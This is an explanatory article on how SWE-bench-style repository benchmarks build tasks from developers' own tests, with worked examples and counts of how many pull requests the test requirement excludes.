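# Existing tests in SWE-bench-style coding benchmarks: which commits they allow and what the scores measure

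## What is a repository-level coding benchmark, and why do most use a project's own tests?

A repository-level coding benchmark measures how well an AI system can change an existing software project. Each task supplies the project's files as they stood at some past moment and describes something to fix or add. The AI system edits the files, and a grading program checks whether the edit works. Most systems tested today are agents, meaning language models that can search files, run commands and revise their work over many steps. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known repository-level benchmark, with 2,294 past problems from 12 open-source Python projects. It grades solutions by running tests written by the projects' own developers, and most later benchmarks do the same.

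### A bug, its fix and its test

In an invented example, a Python library for online shops is stored in a repository, which holds the project's files and the history of changes to them. Each recorded change is called a commit. One function, `parse_price`, turns text such as "80" into a number. A user notices that it turns "1,250" into 1 and opens an issue, which is a ticket for reporting bugs or requesting features. A developer finds that the function keeps only the text before the first comma and changes one line to fix it.

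```python
# old code
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.split(",")[0])

# corrected code
def parse_price(text):
    return float(text.replace(",", ""))

# new test
def test_thousands_separator():
    assert parse_price("1,250") == 1250
```

The developer also adds a unit test, a few lines of code that run one small piece of the program and compare the result with an expected value. The library already has dozens of these, including one that checks that "80" gives 80, and together they form its test suite. The developer sends the fix and the new test to the project's maintainers as a pull request, a proposed set of commits that the maintainers review and may merge into the project.

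People who build benchmarks split a pull request like this into a reference patch, which is the corrected line, and a test patch, which is the new test. The new test is a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code. The test for "80" passes on both, so it is a pass-to-pass test, which helps catch a repair that breaks something else.

Suppose an agent receives the issue but never sees the new test, and it writes `text.replace(",", "", 1)`, which removes only the first comma. The test passes because "1,250" gives 1250, but "1,250,000" crashes the function. This is a false acceptance, where the tests pass a wrong or incomplete solution. A false rejection, where the tests fail a correct solution, is just as easy to produce. Suppose the developer had also decided that empty text should count as a price of zero and had added a test for it, though the user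 never mentioned empty text. An agent that fixed only the commas would fail that test despite doing everything the user asked for.

### What automatic grading needs

*Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines an issue-resolution task as an issue description, a codebase and a set of tests. The agent uses the description and the codebase to write a patch. The grader applies the patch, runs the tests and records a result $r_i$ for task $i$, which is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The score over $n$ tasks is the resolved rate, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$.

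According to *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), grading by tests requires suitable tests, a separate setup for each repository and a test run for every candidate solution. An old snapshot of a project runs only in an environment with the right language version and libraries. Human reviewers could read the patches instead, but the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) judges that impractical as a routine for benchmarks with hundreds of tasks. Reviewing is harder still for new features, where a change may run to about 180 lines.

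A benchmark builder wants an automatic check that rarely accepts wrong code or rejects correct code. Researchers had tried several such checks before 2023.

### Comparing texts

The easiest way to check a solution is to compare its text with that of a reference solution. One common measure was BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. Even in `parse_price`, this kind of comparison would score a faulty solution above a correct one. The faulty `text.replace(",", "", 1)` differs from the reference patch by only a few characters, so it would score better than `"".join(text.split(","))`, which strips the commas correctly but looks quite different from the reference.

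Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made this objection in general form in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, arguing that text matching cannot account for the great many programs that behave identically to a reference. They also tested this on the output of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. For each problem in their test set, they compared the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect solutions and found that the two ranges overlapped heavily, with incorrect programs often scoring higher than correct ones. They plotted only four problems, picked at random, but the objection hardly depends on the number plotted. Researchers still often use text matching when they have no unit tests, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024).

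### HumanEval: tests written for the puzzle

Chen and colleagues ran the code instead of matching text. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A typical problem gives the name of a function and a sentence or two on what it should do, such as adding up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The model writes the body, and the solution counts as correct if it passes every test. The team wrote all the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which hosts most open-source projects and many published solutions to existing puzzles.

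Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, they generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ over the problems. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, all fail. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt, and GPT-3, a general language model of the time, solved none.

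Chen and colleagues thought the most convincing argument for using tests was that developers themselves judge code by them, and most organisations will not accept new code until it passes. The same argument applies to whole repositories with little change, and the SWE-bench team later relied on much the same idea.

One weakness of hand-written tests is that people write too few of them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that pass rates fell for almost every model, by up to 28.9%, when researchers added many more tests to the HumanEval problems. The original tests had therefore accepted a lot of wrong code. HumanEval does have the advantage that the same people wrote the descriptions and the tests, so they could make the two agree. But it cannot show whether a model can navigate a large project, because each problem stands alone and takes a few lines to solve.

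### Defects4J: real bugs, if a test exposes them

The use of real projects came from research on software testing. Researchers in that field need faulty programs to try their tools on, and for a long time they mostly made their own, either by planting bugs by hand or by generating mutants, which are deliberately broken versions of a correct program. *Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) offered a database of 357 real bugs from five open-source Java programs. Each bug came with a test suite that exposes it.

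A bug had to have that last property to be included. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), a companion paper, describes the selection. The team began with 1,179 pairs of program versions in which a developer had marked the later one as a bug fix. They dropped pairs with compilation errors they could not easily repair, which left 836. They then kept a bug only if the developers' test suite for the fixed version contained a test that passed on that version and failed on the faulty one because of the bug, which left 437. Finally, they read every fix by hand and separated it from unrelated edits where they could, ending with 357 bugs.

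Requiring a test that exposes the bug removed 399 of the 836 commits, the largest single cut. Not all of the 399 were real fixes that lacked a test. In some, the developer had changed only tests, configuration or documentation, and in others the one failing test failed for an unrelated reason, such as random behaviour. Still, the test requirement, the rule that a past change can become a task only if it came with tests, was in use nine years before SWE-bench. Defects4J now holds 854 bugs from 17 projects and still applies this requirement. Each bug must have a filed issue and a test that failed before the fix and passes after it.

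Researchers soon used Defects4J to evaluate automatic repair, in which a program searches for a patch that makes a failing test pass. This work gave early evidence of how far a project's own tests can be trusted to grade patches. Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, found that repair tools could produce patches that passed the tests for 47 of the bugs. After examining 84 patches by hand, they concluded that the tools had correctly fixed only 9 bugs. Because the tools used the tests to guide their search, this is a harder case for test-based grading than one in which the solver never sees the tests.

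In *Comparing Developer-Provided to User-Provided Tests for Fault Localization and Automated Program Repair*, Just, Parnin and colleagues (2018) took 100 of the bugs and compared the test in the user's original report, or one they built from that report, with the test the developer committed alongside the fix. Developers had adopted only 20% of the users' tests as submitted. They usually wrote a more targeted test after working out the cause of the bug. In one case, the user supplied a single failing input, and the developer kept it and added three more. For 7% of the bugs, the old suite contained tests that required the wrong behaviour, and the developer had to correct those along with the code.

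A developer's test can therefore contain information that the bug report lacks. This gives a hint to a repair tool that has access to the test, but an agent that has only the report may be tested on a requirement the report doesn't mention.

### The case for developer tests in 2023

SWE-bench, by Jimenez and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It gives a language model a plain-language description and hides the tests, as HumanEval does. Its tasks come from the history of real projects, and each must have a test that fails before the human fix and passes after it, as in Defects4J.

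The SWE-bench paper presents realism as the main advantage of its design. The task descriptions are issues that people filed, and the solutions are changes that maintainers accepted. An average task involves a codebase of about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, and the reference patch edits 33 lines across three functions. Finding those lines is a large part of the work, and no HumanEval problem requires it.

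Using the projects' own tests also let SWE-bench grade by execution, with far more tests than any team would write by hand. The average task has about 121 tests, compared with 7.7 in HumanEval. At least one is a fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 others check that older functions still work. SWE-bench argues that because the tests check behaviour, a model is free to solve the problem differently from the human developer.

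Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests from one pull request reflect one way of dividing up the code, including which functions exist and what arguments they take, so the grader may penalise an equally valid design. The SWE-bench team addressed part of this problem by removing tasks whose tests call a function or class that the reference patch introduces, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. That filter would not catch the rule about empty text in the `parse_price` example, where the function already exists and only the expected behaviour is unstated. The team also conceded that passing tests is not enough to show that code is good, since model-written solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones.

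Jimenez and colleagues' remaining argument was that the same collection process would work on any Python repository on GitHub with "minimal human intervention". Builders can therefore keep adding tasks, including ones from issues newer than a model's training data, whose solutions the model cannot have memorised. The claim of minimal intervention was fair for the tests, which the developers had already written, but the team read each project's installation guides and set up one environment by hand for every release version. Later builders have automated much of that step, which makes the argument stronger now than in 2023.

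This design is now common. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026), a benchmark with a different aim, calls a real issue, a repository snapshot and executable tests the "now-standard setting". *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) lists SWE-bench, FEA-Bench, SWE-bench Pro, FeatureBench and Harvest among the benchmarks that recover or select existing tests. Of the papers that *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* covers, 76.4% report the resolved rate.

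The drawback is that a change without tests cannot become a task. If the developer of the invented library had corrected `parse_price` without adding a test, the benchmark could not have used the fix, even though the bug would have been just as real and the fix just as good. The requirement also excludes any work that developers do not normally test. SWE-bench dropped the requirement that a pull request change test files when collecting examples for training a model, because nothing had to be graded. It reports that this allowed a much larger set, which contains 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other Python projects.

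## How does SWE-bench turn a pull request into a graded task?

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and made tasks from the 2,294 that a program could grade. Django, a framework for building websites, supplied 850 of these tasks. One Django task, `django__django-11451`, is small enough to follow from the bug report to the final score. Its name combines the repository's name with the pull request's number.

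### Choosing pull requests

Jimenez and colleagues started from a list of the Python packages downloaded most in August 2023. They preferred popular projects because these tend to be better maintained, with clearer rules for contributors and better test coverage. This choice favoured well-tested code before the team looked at any pull requests.

Their script kept a pull request if it met three conditions:

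1. The maintainers had merged it, so its code had become part of the project.
2. It resolved at least one issue. The script searched the title, the description and the commit messages for an issue number that follows a word such as "fixes" or "closes".
3. It edited a file whose path contains a word such as "test" or "testing".

Editing a test file is weak evidence that a developer wrote a test. A developer who only corrected a typo in a test file would meet the third condition. The condition also excludes fixes that a developer checked by hand and committed without changing a test file. Jimenez and colleagues took the edit as a sign that the contributor had probably written a test, and checked this later by running the code.

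### Splitting the pull request

For each pull request, the script first records the base commit, which is the state of the project that the developer started from. The team also copied every repository to an account of its own, because a project can rewrite its history, which could delete that snapshot.

The task description comes from the titles and text of the linked issues. Jimenez and colleagues included issue comments only if they were posted before the pull request's first commit, which keeps later discussion of the solution out of the task.

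The issue in the Django task is a ticket about logging in. A Django site can have several login methods, which Django tries in turn, so an attempt meant for one method may reach another with no username or password. Augustin reported in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None* that when this happened, the standard method pointlessly searched the database for a user with no username and then ran the password hasher, a deliberately slow function that scrambles a password so that the site never has to store the original.

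The script puts each of the developer's changes into the test patch if the file's path contains a test-related word, and into the reference patch otherwise. To check this split, the team applied both patches to the old code and confirmed that the tests behaved as they had with the original pull request.

The reference patch for the Django task appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of a 500-task selection from the benchmark. It adds two lines to one function:

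```python
# Django's standard login method, shortened
def authenticate(self, request, username=None, password=None, **kwargs):
    # some sites use another field, such as email, as the username
    if username is None:
        username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
    # the reference patch adds the next two lines
    if username is None or password is None:
        return
    # search the database for the user, then check the password
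    ...
```

Augustin had proposed exactly these two lines in the ticket. The cut-off date for comments doesn't filter out his suggestion, because it is part of the issue itself. An agent given this task already has the code and only has to put it in the right place.

The matching test is probably `test_authentication_without_credentials`. It appears in the login tests of a later Django release, in the copy of *test_auth_backends.py* that the Linux distribution Debian ships. The test tries to log in with no details, then with only a username, then with only a password. It passes only if Django makes no database query and computes no hash in any of these cases. The old code makes a query in all three, so it fails, while the code with the two extra lines passes. The test fits the ticket so closely that it almost certainly came with the fix.

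### Running the tests twice

To run the tests on old code, Jimenez and colleagues used one environment for each release of a project. A separate environment for each task would have been the most reliable to install but would have taken too much manual work, and a single environment for each project would have failed on older versions. The SWE-bench website now describes a separate Docker image (a packaged environment that behaves the same way on different machines) for each task.

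Once the environment is ready, a validation script resets the project to the base commit, installs it and applies the test patch. It runs the tests and saves the log. Then it applies the reference patch, runs the same tests again and saves a second log. SWE-bench discards the candidate task if any of these steps fails.

The script runs every test in the files that the test patch edits, but not the rest of the project's suite. For the Django task, it would run the other login tests but not, for example, the tests for rendering web forms. A repair can therefore count as a success even if it breaks something covered only by tests in other files.

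A small program for each project reads the two logs and records whether each test passed or failed. Comparing these results gives the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass lists. Tests that fail both times, or that pass before the human fix and fail after it, don't count in grading. A task needs at least one fail-to-pass test, so the pull request that only corrected a typo in a test file is excluded at this point because it changes no results.

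SWE-bench tasks have an average of 9.1 fail-to-pass tests, but one task has 1,633 and 60% have exactly one. For that 60%, the benchmark uses a single test to check whether the agent did what the issue asked for.

SWE-bench runs the tests once before and once after the fix, so chance can also affect the results. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reused the same tasks to measure how well AI systems write tests, which required every reference patch to pass reliably. In 311 of the 2,294 tasks, the run produced errors or some of the developers' tests failed even with the human fix in place. The paper traces these failures mainly to Django tests in which a web request sometimes returned a server error, a faulty test setup in the documentation tool Sphinx, and slow tests in the algebra library SymPy that ran out of time. Some of the failures may reflect the machines and settings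 used in the study, but an agent with a perfect solution could still fail such a task.

### The import-error filter

To exclude tests that depend on a name the developer invented, Jimenez and colleagues removed every task whose log from before the reference patch contained an `ImportError` or an `AttributeError`. Python raises an `ImportError` when code imports something that doesn't exist, and an `AttributeError` when code uses a function or value that an object lacks.

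Suppose the developer of the shop library had moved the comma handling into a new function, `strip_separators`, and tested that function directly. The test would stop with an `ImportError` on the old code. An agent that handled commas correctly inside `parse_price` would still fail the test if it didn't define `strip_separators`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue.

The error message is only a rough guide to whether a task is fair. Suppose a user reports that `parse_price(None)` crashes because the old code calls `split` on something that isn't text. A test for this bug produces an `AttributeError`, which is the same error a test can produce when it uses a name invented in the pull request. The filter therefore removes the task, although a solver wouldn't have to guess any names. It also removes a task whose feature request names the required function, if the test produces one of these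 errors.

The filter also lets some unfair tasks through. A test that uses a new parameter of an old function raises a `TypeError`, which is not on the filter's list of errors. OpenAI found another unfair task that passed the filter, `pylint-4551`, whose tests import a function whose name isn't in the issue.

### The scoring rule

Let $C$ be the codebase at the base commit, $T$ the test patch, $g$ the reference patch and $p$ the patch that the agent wrote. The plus sign means that the grader applies one after another. The two lists of tests from the validation runs are

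$$F = \{t : t \text{ fails on } C+T \text{ and passes on } C+T+g\}$$

$$P = \{t : t \text{ passes on } C+T \text{ and on } C+T+g\}$$

where $F$ holds the fail-to-pass tests and $P$ the pass-to-pass tests. The score for the task is

$$r(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every } t \in F \cup P \text{ passes on } C+T+p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The resolved rate is the average of these scores. The reference patch $g$ helps define the two lists, but the grader never compares the text of $g$ with $p$.

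A test that is missing from the log counts as a failure. A patch also fails if the grader cannot apply it, even after trying to repair it by trimming surplus lines and recalculating line numbers. In 2023, when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2, an Anthropic model, files picked by a simple text search, only 43% of its answers were patches that applied. The rest failed before the grader ran any tests on them.

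The rule gives no partial credit. To see what this scoring leaves out, Jimenez and colleagues grouped the patches that applied successfully by their test results. Most of the unsuccessful ones passed no fail-to-pass tests, and 60 to 70% of these still passed all the pass-to-pass tests. The team labelled this last group "No-Op", meaning that the change had no effect. The label is slightly too strong, because when a task has only one fail-to-pass test, a partial solution can fail it and be labelled "No-Op" too.

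### Scoring five versions of the Django task

Two older tests show what the pass-to-pass list adds. The first came from a security problem that someone reported to Django about 13 years ago. The login function hashed the password only if the username existed, so it answered almost instantly when the username did not exist. An attacker could time the answers and learn who had an account. Django's commit *Fixed #20760 -- Reduced timing variation in ModelBackend* fixed this by making the function compute one dummy hash for unknown users. It also added `test_authentication_timing`, which counts the hashes. The code that Augustin quoted in the later ticket already contains the dummy hash, so this test is older than the two-line fix.

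The other test logs in with an email address on a site that uses email in place of a username. It too is in Debian's copy of the test file, and it covers a feature that the old code already had. Assuming that it is as old as the feature, the results for five versions of the function follow from reading the code:

| Version of the function | Missing details (new test) | Timing (old test) | Email login (old test) | Score |
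|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old code, no fix | fail | pass | pass | 0 |
| Reference patch | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| Returns early only if the username is missing | fail | pass | pass | 0 |
| The two reference lines, at the top of the function | pass | pass | fail | 0 |
| Reference patch, with the dummy hash deleted | pass | fail | pass | 0 |

The version that checks only the username does what the ticket's title asks. It passes two of the three cases in the new test, but a login with a username and no password still causes a query, and one failed case fails the whole test. This patch would count as a "No-Op" based on its test results. The score of zero is fair, though, because the body of the ticket also covers missing passwords.

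An agent might well delete the dummy hash, since the ticket reports needless hashing. That patch would bring back the old security hole, but it would pass the new test, and only the timing test would keep it from getting a full score.

Putting the two lines at the top of the function is a subtler mistake. On a site that uses email, `username` is empty until the function has looked for the email address, so an early return locks everyone out. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 made this mistake when OpenAI tested whether models had seen the benchmark's answers in training. OpenAI gave it the name of the task and part of the ticket's title, and asked for the fix from memory. GPT-5.2 produced the correct two lines but put them at the top, in a patch it labelled approximate. OpenAI described the result as the exact reference patch. The text of the two patches is almost identical, but the reference patch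 passes the email test and GPT-5.2's fails it.

### When the tests came into being

"Pre-existing" tests in SWE-bench can be older than the benchmark or older than the fix. All of the tests are older than the benchmark, since Jimenez and colleagues wrote none of them. Whether a test is older than the fix depends mostly on which list it is in. The timing test had been in Django's suite for years before Augustin's ticket, but the test for missing login details most likely arrived in the same pull request as the fix.

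Mündler and colleagues counted fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests across the 1,983 tasks they kept. Before the repair, the average task had about 123 tests. Of these, 116.7 passed both before and after the reference patch, and 0.0 (rounded to one decimal place) went from failing to passing. The test patches added 2.9 tests on average, of which 2.0 were fail-to-pass and 0.9 pass-to-pass. The test patches therefore supplied practically every fail-to-pass test but fewer than 1% of the pass-to-pass tests.

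Their average of 2.0 fail-to-pass tests per task is well below the 9.1 that Jimenez and colleagues give for the full benchmark. A few tasks with hundreds of tests each may explain part of the gap. The split between old and new tests is very uneven whichever average is right.

The old suites probably contain few fail-to-pass tests, because such a test would already have been failing, and developers usually notice that. On average, the old tests ran 70% of the lines that the repair later changed, but they didn't check the result that was wrong. In the shop library, for example, the old test for "80" runs the faulty line in `parse_price` and passes.

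Old and new tests are harder to separate when a developer edits a test instead of adding one. Mündler and colleagues found that 71% of the test patches only add new test functions, 28% change existing ones and 1% remove some. An edited test may keep a name it has had for years and still be fail-to-pass, because it now checks for something new. An average of 1.5 old tests per task passed on the old code and failed after the human fix, which can happen when a test checks for the behaviour that the developer set out to change. The developer then has to edit the test. In Defects4J, Just and colleagues had also found old tests that passed only when the bug was present.

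The age of a test also determines whether an agent can use it. The agent receives the project as it stood before the repair, including the old test files, so it can run the timing test as often as it likes and see that deleting the dummy hash makes it fail. The fail-to-pass tests, which check the new behaviour, stay hidden until grading.

Only tests written or changed for the repair meet the test requirement. SWE-bench could not have used Augustin's ticket without such a test, however many passing tests Django already had around its login code.

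## How many real changes does the test requirement exclude?

In the largest count that separates the test requirement from other filters, 71% of 29.5 million GitHub pull requests change no test file, so a benchmark that relies on developer tests can't use them. But benchmarks also usually require a linked issue and an old version of the project that still runs. In the same count, each of those two requirements removed more than 90% of the pull requests that reached it.

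All of these figures start from pull requests, so they leave out changes that developers commit directly without opening one.

### SWE-bench's own counts

For each of their 12 projects, Jimenez and colleagues counted how many pull requests they downloaded, how many became candidates by meeting the conditions on merging, issue links and test files, and how many became finished tasks.

| Project | Pull requests | Candidates | Tasks | Share kept |
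|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 16,914 | 2,880 | 850 | 5.0% |
| Matplotlib | 16,545 | 1,057 | 184 | 1.1% |
| Pylint | 3,848 | 787 | 57 | 1.5% |
| Requests | 2,344 | 84 | 44 | 1.9% |
| All 12 projects | 93,139 | 11,407 | 2,294 | 2.5% |

Django and the charting library Matplotlib started with almost the same number of pull requests, but Django ended up with more than four times as many tasks. Most of the difference comes from the first filter, which 17% of Django's pull requests passed, compared with 6% of Matplotlib's.

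The first cut applies three conditions together, so these counts can't show whether Django's developers simply write more tests. The cut could have removed a Matplotlib pull request because the maintainers never merged it, because its author wrote "see #123" instead of "fixes #123", or because it changed no test file. Across the 12 projects, the first cut removed 81,732 pull requests, which is only an upper limit on how many the test-file condition removed.

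The second cut also removed candidates for several reasons. Jimenez and colleagues say that about half of the candidates generally failed when the team tried to install the project, apply the patches and run the tests. That would leave roughly 5,700, so the import-error filter and the fail-to-pass rule must have removed about 3,400 more. Candidates removed by the fail-to-pass rule also count as excluded by the test requirement.

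Jimenez and colleagues also collected 19,000 training pairs without requiring test changes. Dropping that requirement must have enlarged the training set, but we can't tell by how much because the pairs come from 37 projects outside the benchmark. The pairs outnumber the benchmark's tasks by more than eight to one, but unlike the tasks, their code never had to be run. The benchmark's 11,407 candidates are a closer match because they are pull requests that had not been run yet either. The benchmark had about 950 candidates per project even with the test requirement, while the training set has about 510 pairs per project without it.

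### Counting each filter separately

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks in 20 programming languages for training agents and reports how many pull requests remained after each filter. The percentages below are calculated from these counts.

| Condition added | Pull requests left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29,511,758 | |
| Changes a test file | 8,593,722 | 70.9% |
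| Links to an issue | 805,598 | 90.6% |
| Comes from a sufficiently active repository | 583,809 | 27.5% |
| Runs, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 92.9% |
| Has a clear issue description | 33,049 | 20.1% |
| Gives the same results in three runs | 32,079 | 2.9% |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. The test filter removed 20.9 million pull requests, far more than all the later filters combined, but it came first, when there were the most to remove. The issue-link requirement and the attempt to run the code each removed a larger share of the pull requests that reached them.

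Developers who link their work to issues may also be more careful about testing, in which case the test filter would remove a smaller share of issue-linked changes than of all changes. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Python collection, started with about 450,000 pull requests that were already linked to issues. About 153,400 (34%) were left after it required test changes and applied several other filters, such as a limit of 15 changed files. The test requirement therefore excluded at most 66% of these issue-linked changes, and probably less, because the other filters must have removed some of them.

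The larger count's figure of 29% of pull requests with tests is approximate. The script for SWE-rebench V2 counts a file as a test file if "test" or "e2e" (short for end-to-end) appears anywhere in its path. It would wrongly count a non-test file called `latest.py`, and it would miss a test file called `user.spec.ts` unless a folder name in the path contained one of those terms. It also misses tests written in the same file as the code, which some languages allow.

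Badertdinov and colleagues required merged pull requests and permissive licences, but their published counts don't list these conditions separately. If the conditions were applied at the same step as the issue link, the link requirement alone removed less than the reported 90.6%.

### How much of the loss comes from failed builds?

Of the 583,809 pull requests, 41,349 became tasks. Some of the others were dropped because the project never ran, and some because it ran but no test went from failing to passing. The published totals don't separate these two groups, but the way the team set up the projects suggests that failures to run were very common.

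An agent tried once to install each repository, using the snapshot for its most recent candidate task. If the installation succeeded, the team reused the commands for all the older candidates from that repository. Only about 20% of repositories installed successfully. Typical causes of failure were the wrong language version, missing system libraries and packages that needed a private login.

Of the 21,692 repositories, 4,006 supplied at least one task. If these had an average number of candidates each, they held about 108,000 in total, and more than 60% of those did not become tasks. This estimate is rough because candidates are unevenly spread across repositories, but it suggests that many candidates fail even after the project has been made to run once. The same commands may fail on older versions, and some pull requests have no fail-to-pass test.

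More installation attempts would have helped. Badertdinov and colleagues tried their setup agent on 103 tasks from existing benchmarks, each from a different repository and each with instructions they already knew worked. The agent's best configuration succeeded on 27% of the tasks with one attempt and 63% with ten. The single pass over all 21,692 repositories cost only about $1,900 in model use, though building and testing every candidate afterwards took 26,400 hours of computing. A large part of the 92.9% loss therefore reflects how much effort the team chose to spend on installation.

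A second large collection, *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had far fewer failures. It began with about 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025, discarded those that were very large or had no test changes, and prioritized those with linked issues. This left about a million, or 3% of the total, close to the 2.7% in SWE-rebench V2 that had both tests and an issue link. The building agent succeeded on 75.9% of these candidates and produced 717,122 tasks.

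The agent worked on each pull request separately and could keep revising its setup after a failure, instead of trying once per repository. Its task was also easier, because it could write a new test when the developer's tests had no simple way to run. Some of these tasks would therefore have failed under SWE-bench's rules. Even so, the result shows that benchmark builders can recover many failed builds with better tools. A pull request without a test is harder to recover, because a person or a model has to write the test.

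### Does the 29% hold for other projects?

*Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same share in Python projects by a different method. The study collected 610,804 pull requests from 11,854 Python projects with at least 500 stars (users' bookmarks, a common measure of popularity). It kept those with descriptions of moderate length, no images, and changes to no more than five files, all of them Python. Of the pull requests that passed these filters, 102,494, or 28.11%, had test changes, which implies that about 364,600 passed. One passage in the paper gives 28.11% as the share *without* tests, but the count in its appendix shows that it is the share with them.

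The two samples have little in common. SWE-rebench V2 counted tests before filtering for popularity, and its pull requests could be of any size and in many languages. Popular projects might be expected to have more tests, which should have raised the figure from Xu and colleagues well above 29%. Their size limit probably lowered it, because pull requests with tests tend to be larger. They also left out the relatively well-tested projects in SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task selection from SWE-bench. Since some of these choices would raise the figure and others lower it, the close match between 28% and 29% may be partly luck.

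In other projects the share is about twice as high. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories and found that about 60% changed test code. Each repository had at least ten merged pull requests involving coding agents and ten without, all from January 2025 to April 2026, so these were busy projects that had adopted coding agents. An earlier study by the same group, covering four languages, found tests in 40.0% of human pull requests and 42.9% of those involving agents. Milanese and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Levin and Yehudai in which half of 61 Java projects had changed tests in fewer than a quarter of their bug-fixing commits.

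The test requirement might exclude 40% of changes in one group of projects and more than 70% in another. A benchmark builder who chooses well-tested projects loses fewer pull requests to the requirement, but has already left out the projects where untested changes are most common. In SWE-rebench V2, 30% of the repositories (43,348 of 145,306) had no pull request with test changes.

The share of changes that include tests may also be rising as agents write more code. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined agent-written pull requests in projects with more than 100 stars. The share that added or modified a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Much of the increase came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which first appeared in the data in May and went from 31% to 58% in three months. The share for Devin, another coding agent,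 stayed near a third for most of the period. The overall rise therefore reflects which agents people were using as much as any general change in habits.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports a similar share for agent-written changes in Java and Python. Of 4,387 pull requests that changed the program's own code, 49.6% also changed tests. The share was 44% among those that maintainers merged, which are normally the only ones a benchmark can use.

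Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported and human pull requests changed tests at almost the same rate when they pooled all their Java projects. But among pull requests of the same size within the same repository, the odds of a test change were 1.65 times higher with an agent involved. If that pattern holds more widely, the test requirement will exclude a smaller share of changes from a benchmark built from recent code than the 71% it excluded from SWE-rebench V2, whose finished tasks go back to 2014.

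### Keeping the tests but dropping the issue

A developer who notices that `parse_price` mishandles commas may fix it, add a test and open a pull request without anyone filing an issue. SWE-bench would exclude this change, even though the test could be used to grade it. Badertdinov and colleagues released more than 120,000 additional tasks from pull requests with no linked issue, almost four times as many as in their main set. They used only repositories for which they already had working installation commands, and they still required fail-to-pass tests.

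A task without an issue needs a description from another source. The developer's pull request description is risky to use because it often explains the solution. A line such as "remove all commas before converting the text to a number" would reveal the whole fix. The team therefore used back-translation, which means writing a task description from a finished code change. They gave a language model the developer's description and the patch, and told it to explain the problem and the expected behaviour without mentioning file names, function names, code or algorithms.

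The result of these instructions can't be equivalent to a user's report, because the model must also give a short, conceptual account of the root cause. For the shop library, the root cause might be that the function treats a comma as the end of the number. A customer who saw the wrong price would not know that, and working it out is part of an ordinary SWE-bench task.

To see how often the descriptions revealed too much about the implementation, Badertdinov and colleagues wrote new ones for 509 pull requests from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Each task already had a description, written requirements and the names of functions that the tests use. A language model compared the two versions and looked for implementation details that appeared only in the new one. It found none in 392 cases (77.0%) and some in 117 (23.0%). Twelve of those 117, or 2.4% of all 509, contained an explicit solution.

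The comparison is fairly generous because a function name that already appeared in SWE-bench Pro's requirements would not count as a leak, although a user's bug report would seldom include it. If the descriptions were compared with ordinary issues instead, the share with extra help could be higher than 23.0%. The 509 descriptions were a separate test set, so the rate in the 120,000 released tasks may differ. The team describes the larger set as a lower-confidence resource for training and supplies labels for filtering it.

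For SWE-Universe, Chen and colleagues also relaxed the issue requirement. They added 90,571 tasks from 2025 pull requests and used the pull requests' titles and descriptions as the task text. Both teams still started with pull requests that changed tests.

*Longtail-SWE* (Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) kept the test requirement even though suitable changes were scarce. Its 202 tasks cover 13 less common languages, including Haskell, Julia and Swift. Because there were so few candidates, agents repaired unclear descriptions and faulty tests instead of discarding the tasks, with an average of 4.2 rounds of repair for each task that reached the final selection pool. The agents could rewrite a developer's test or add checks to it, but a pull request still needed both a linked issue and a test patch to become a candidate.

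## Which kinds of change are missing as a result?

Documentation changes almost never come with tests, so a benchmark that relies on developer tests excludes nearly all of them. It also excludes most refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). But many of the missing changes are ordinary features and bug fixes whose developers wrote no test. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, features and fixes made up 71% of the agent-written Python pull requests that changed code but no tests, and half of the Java ones.

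### Projects that already test well

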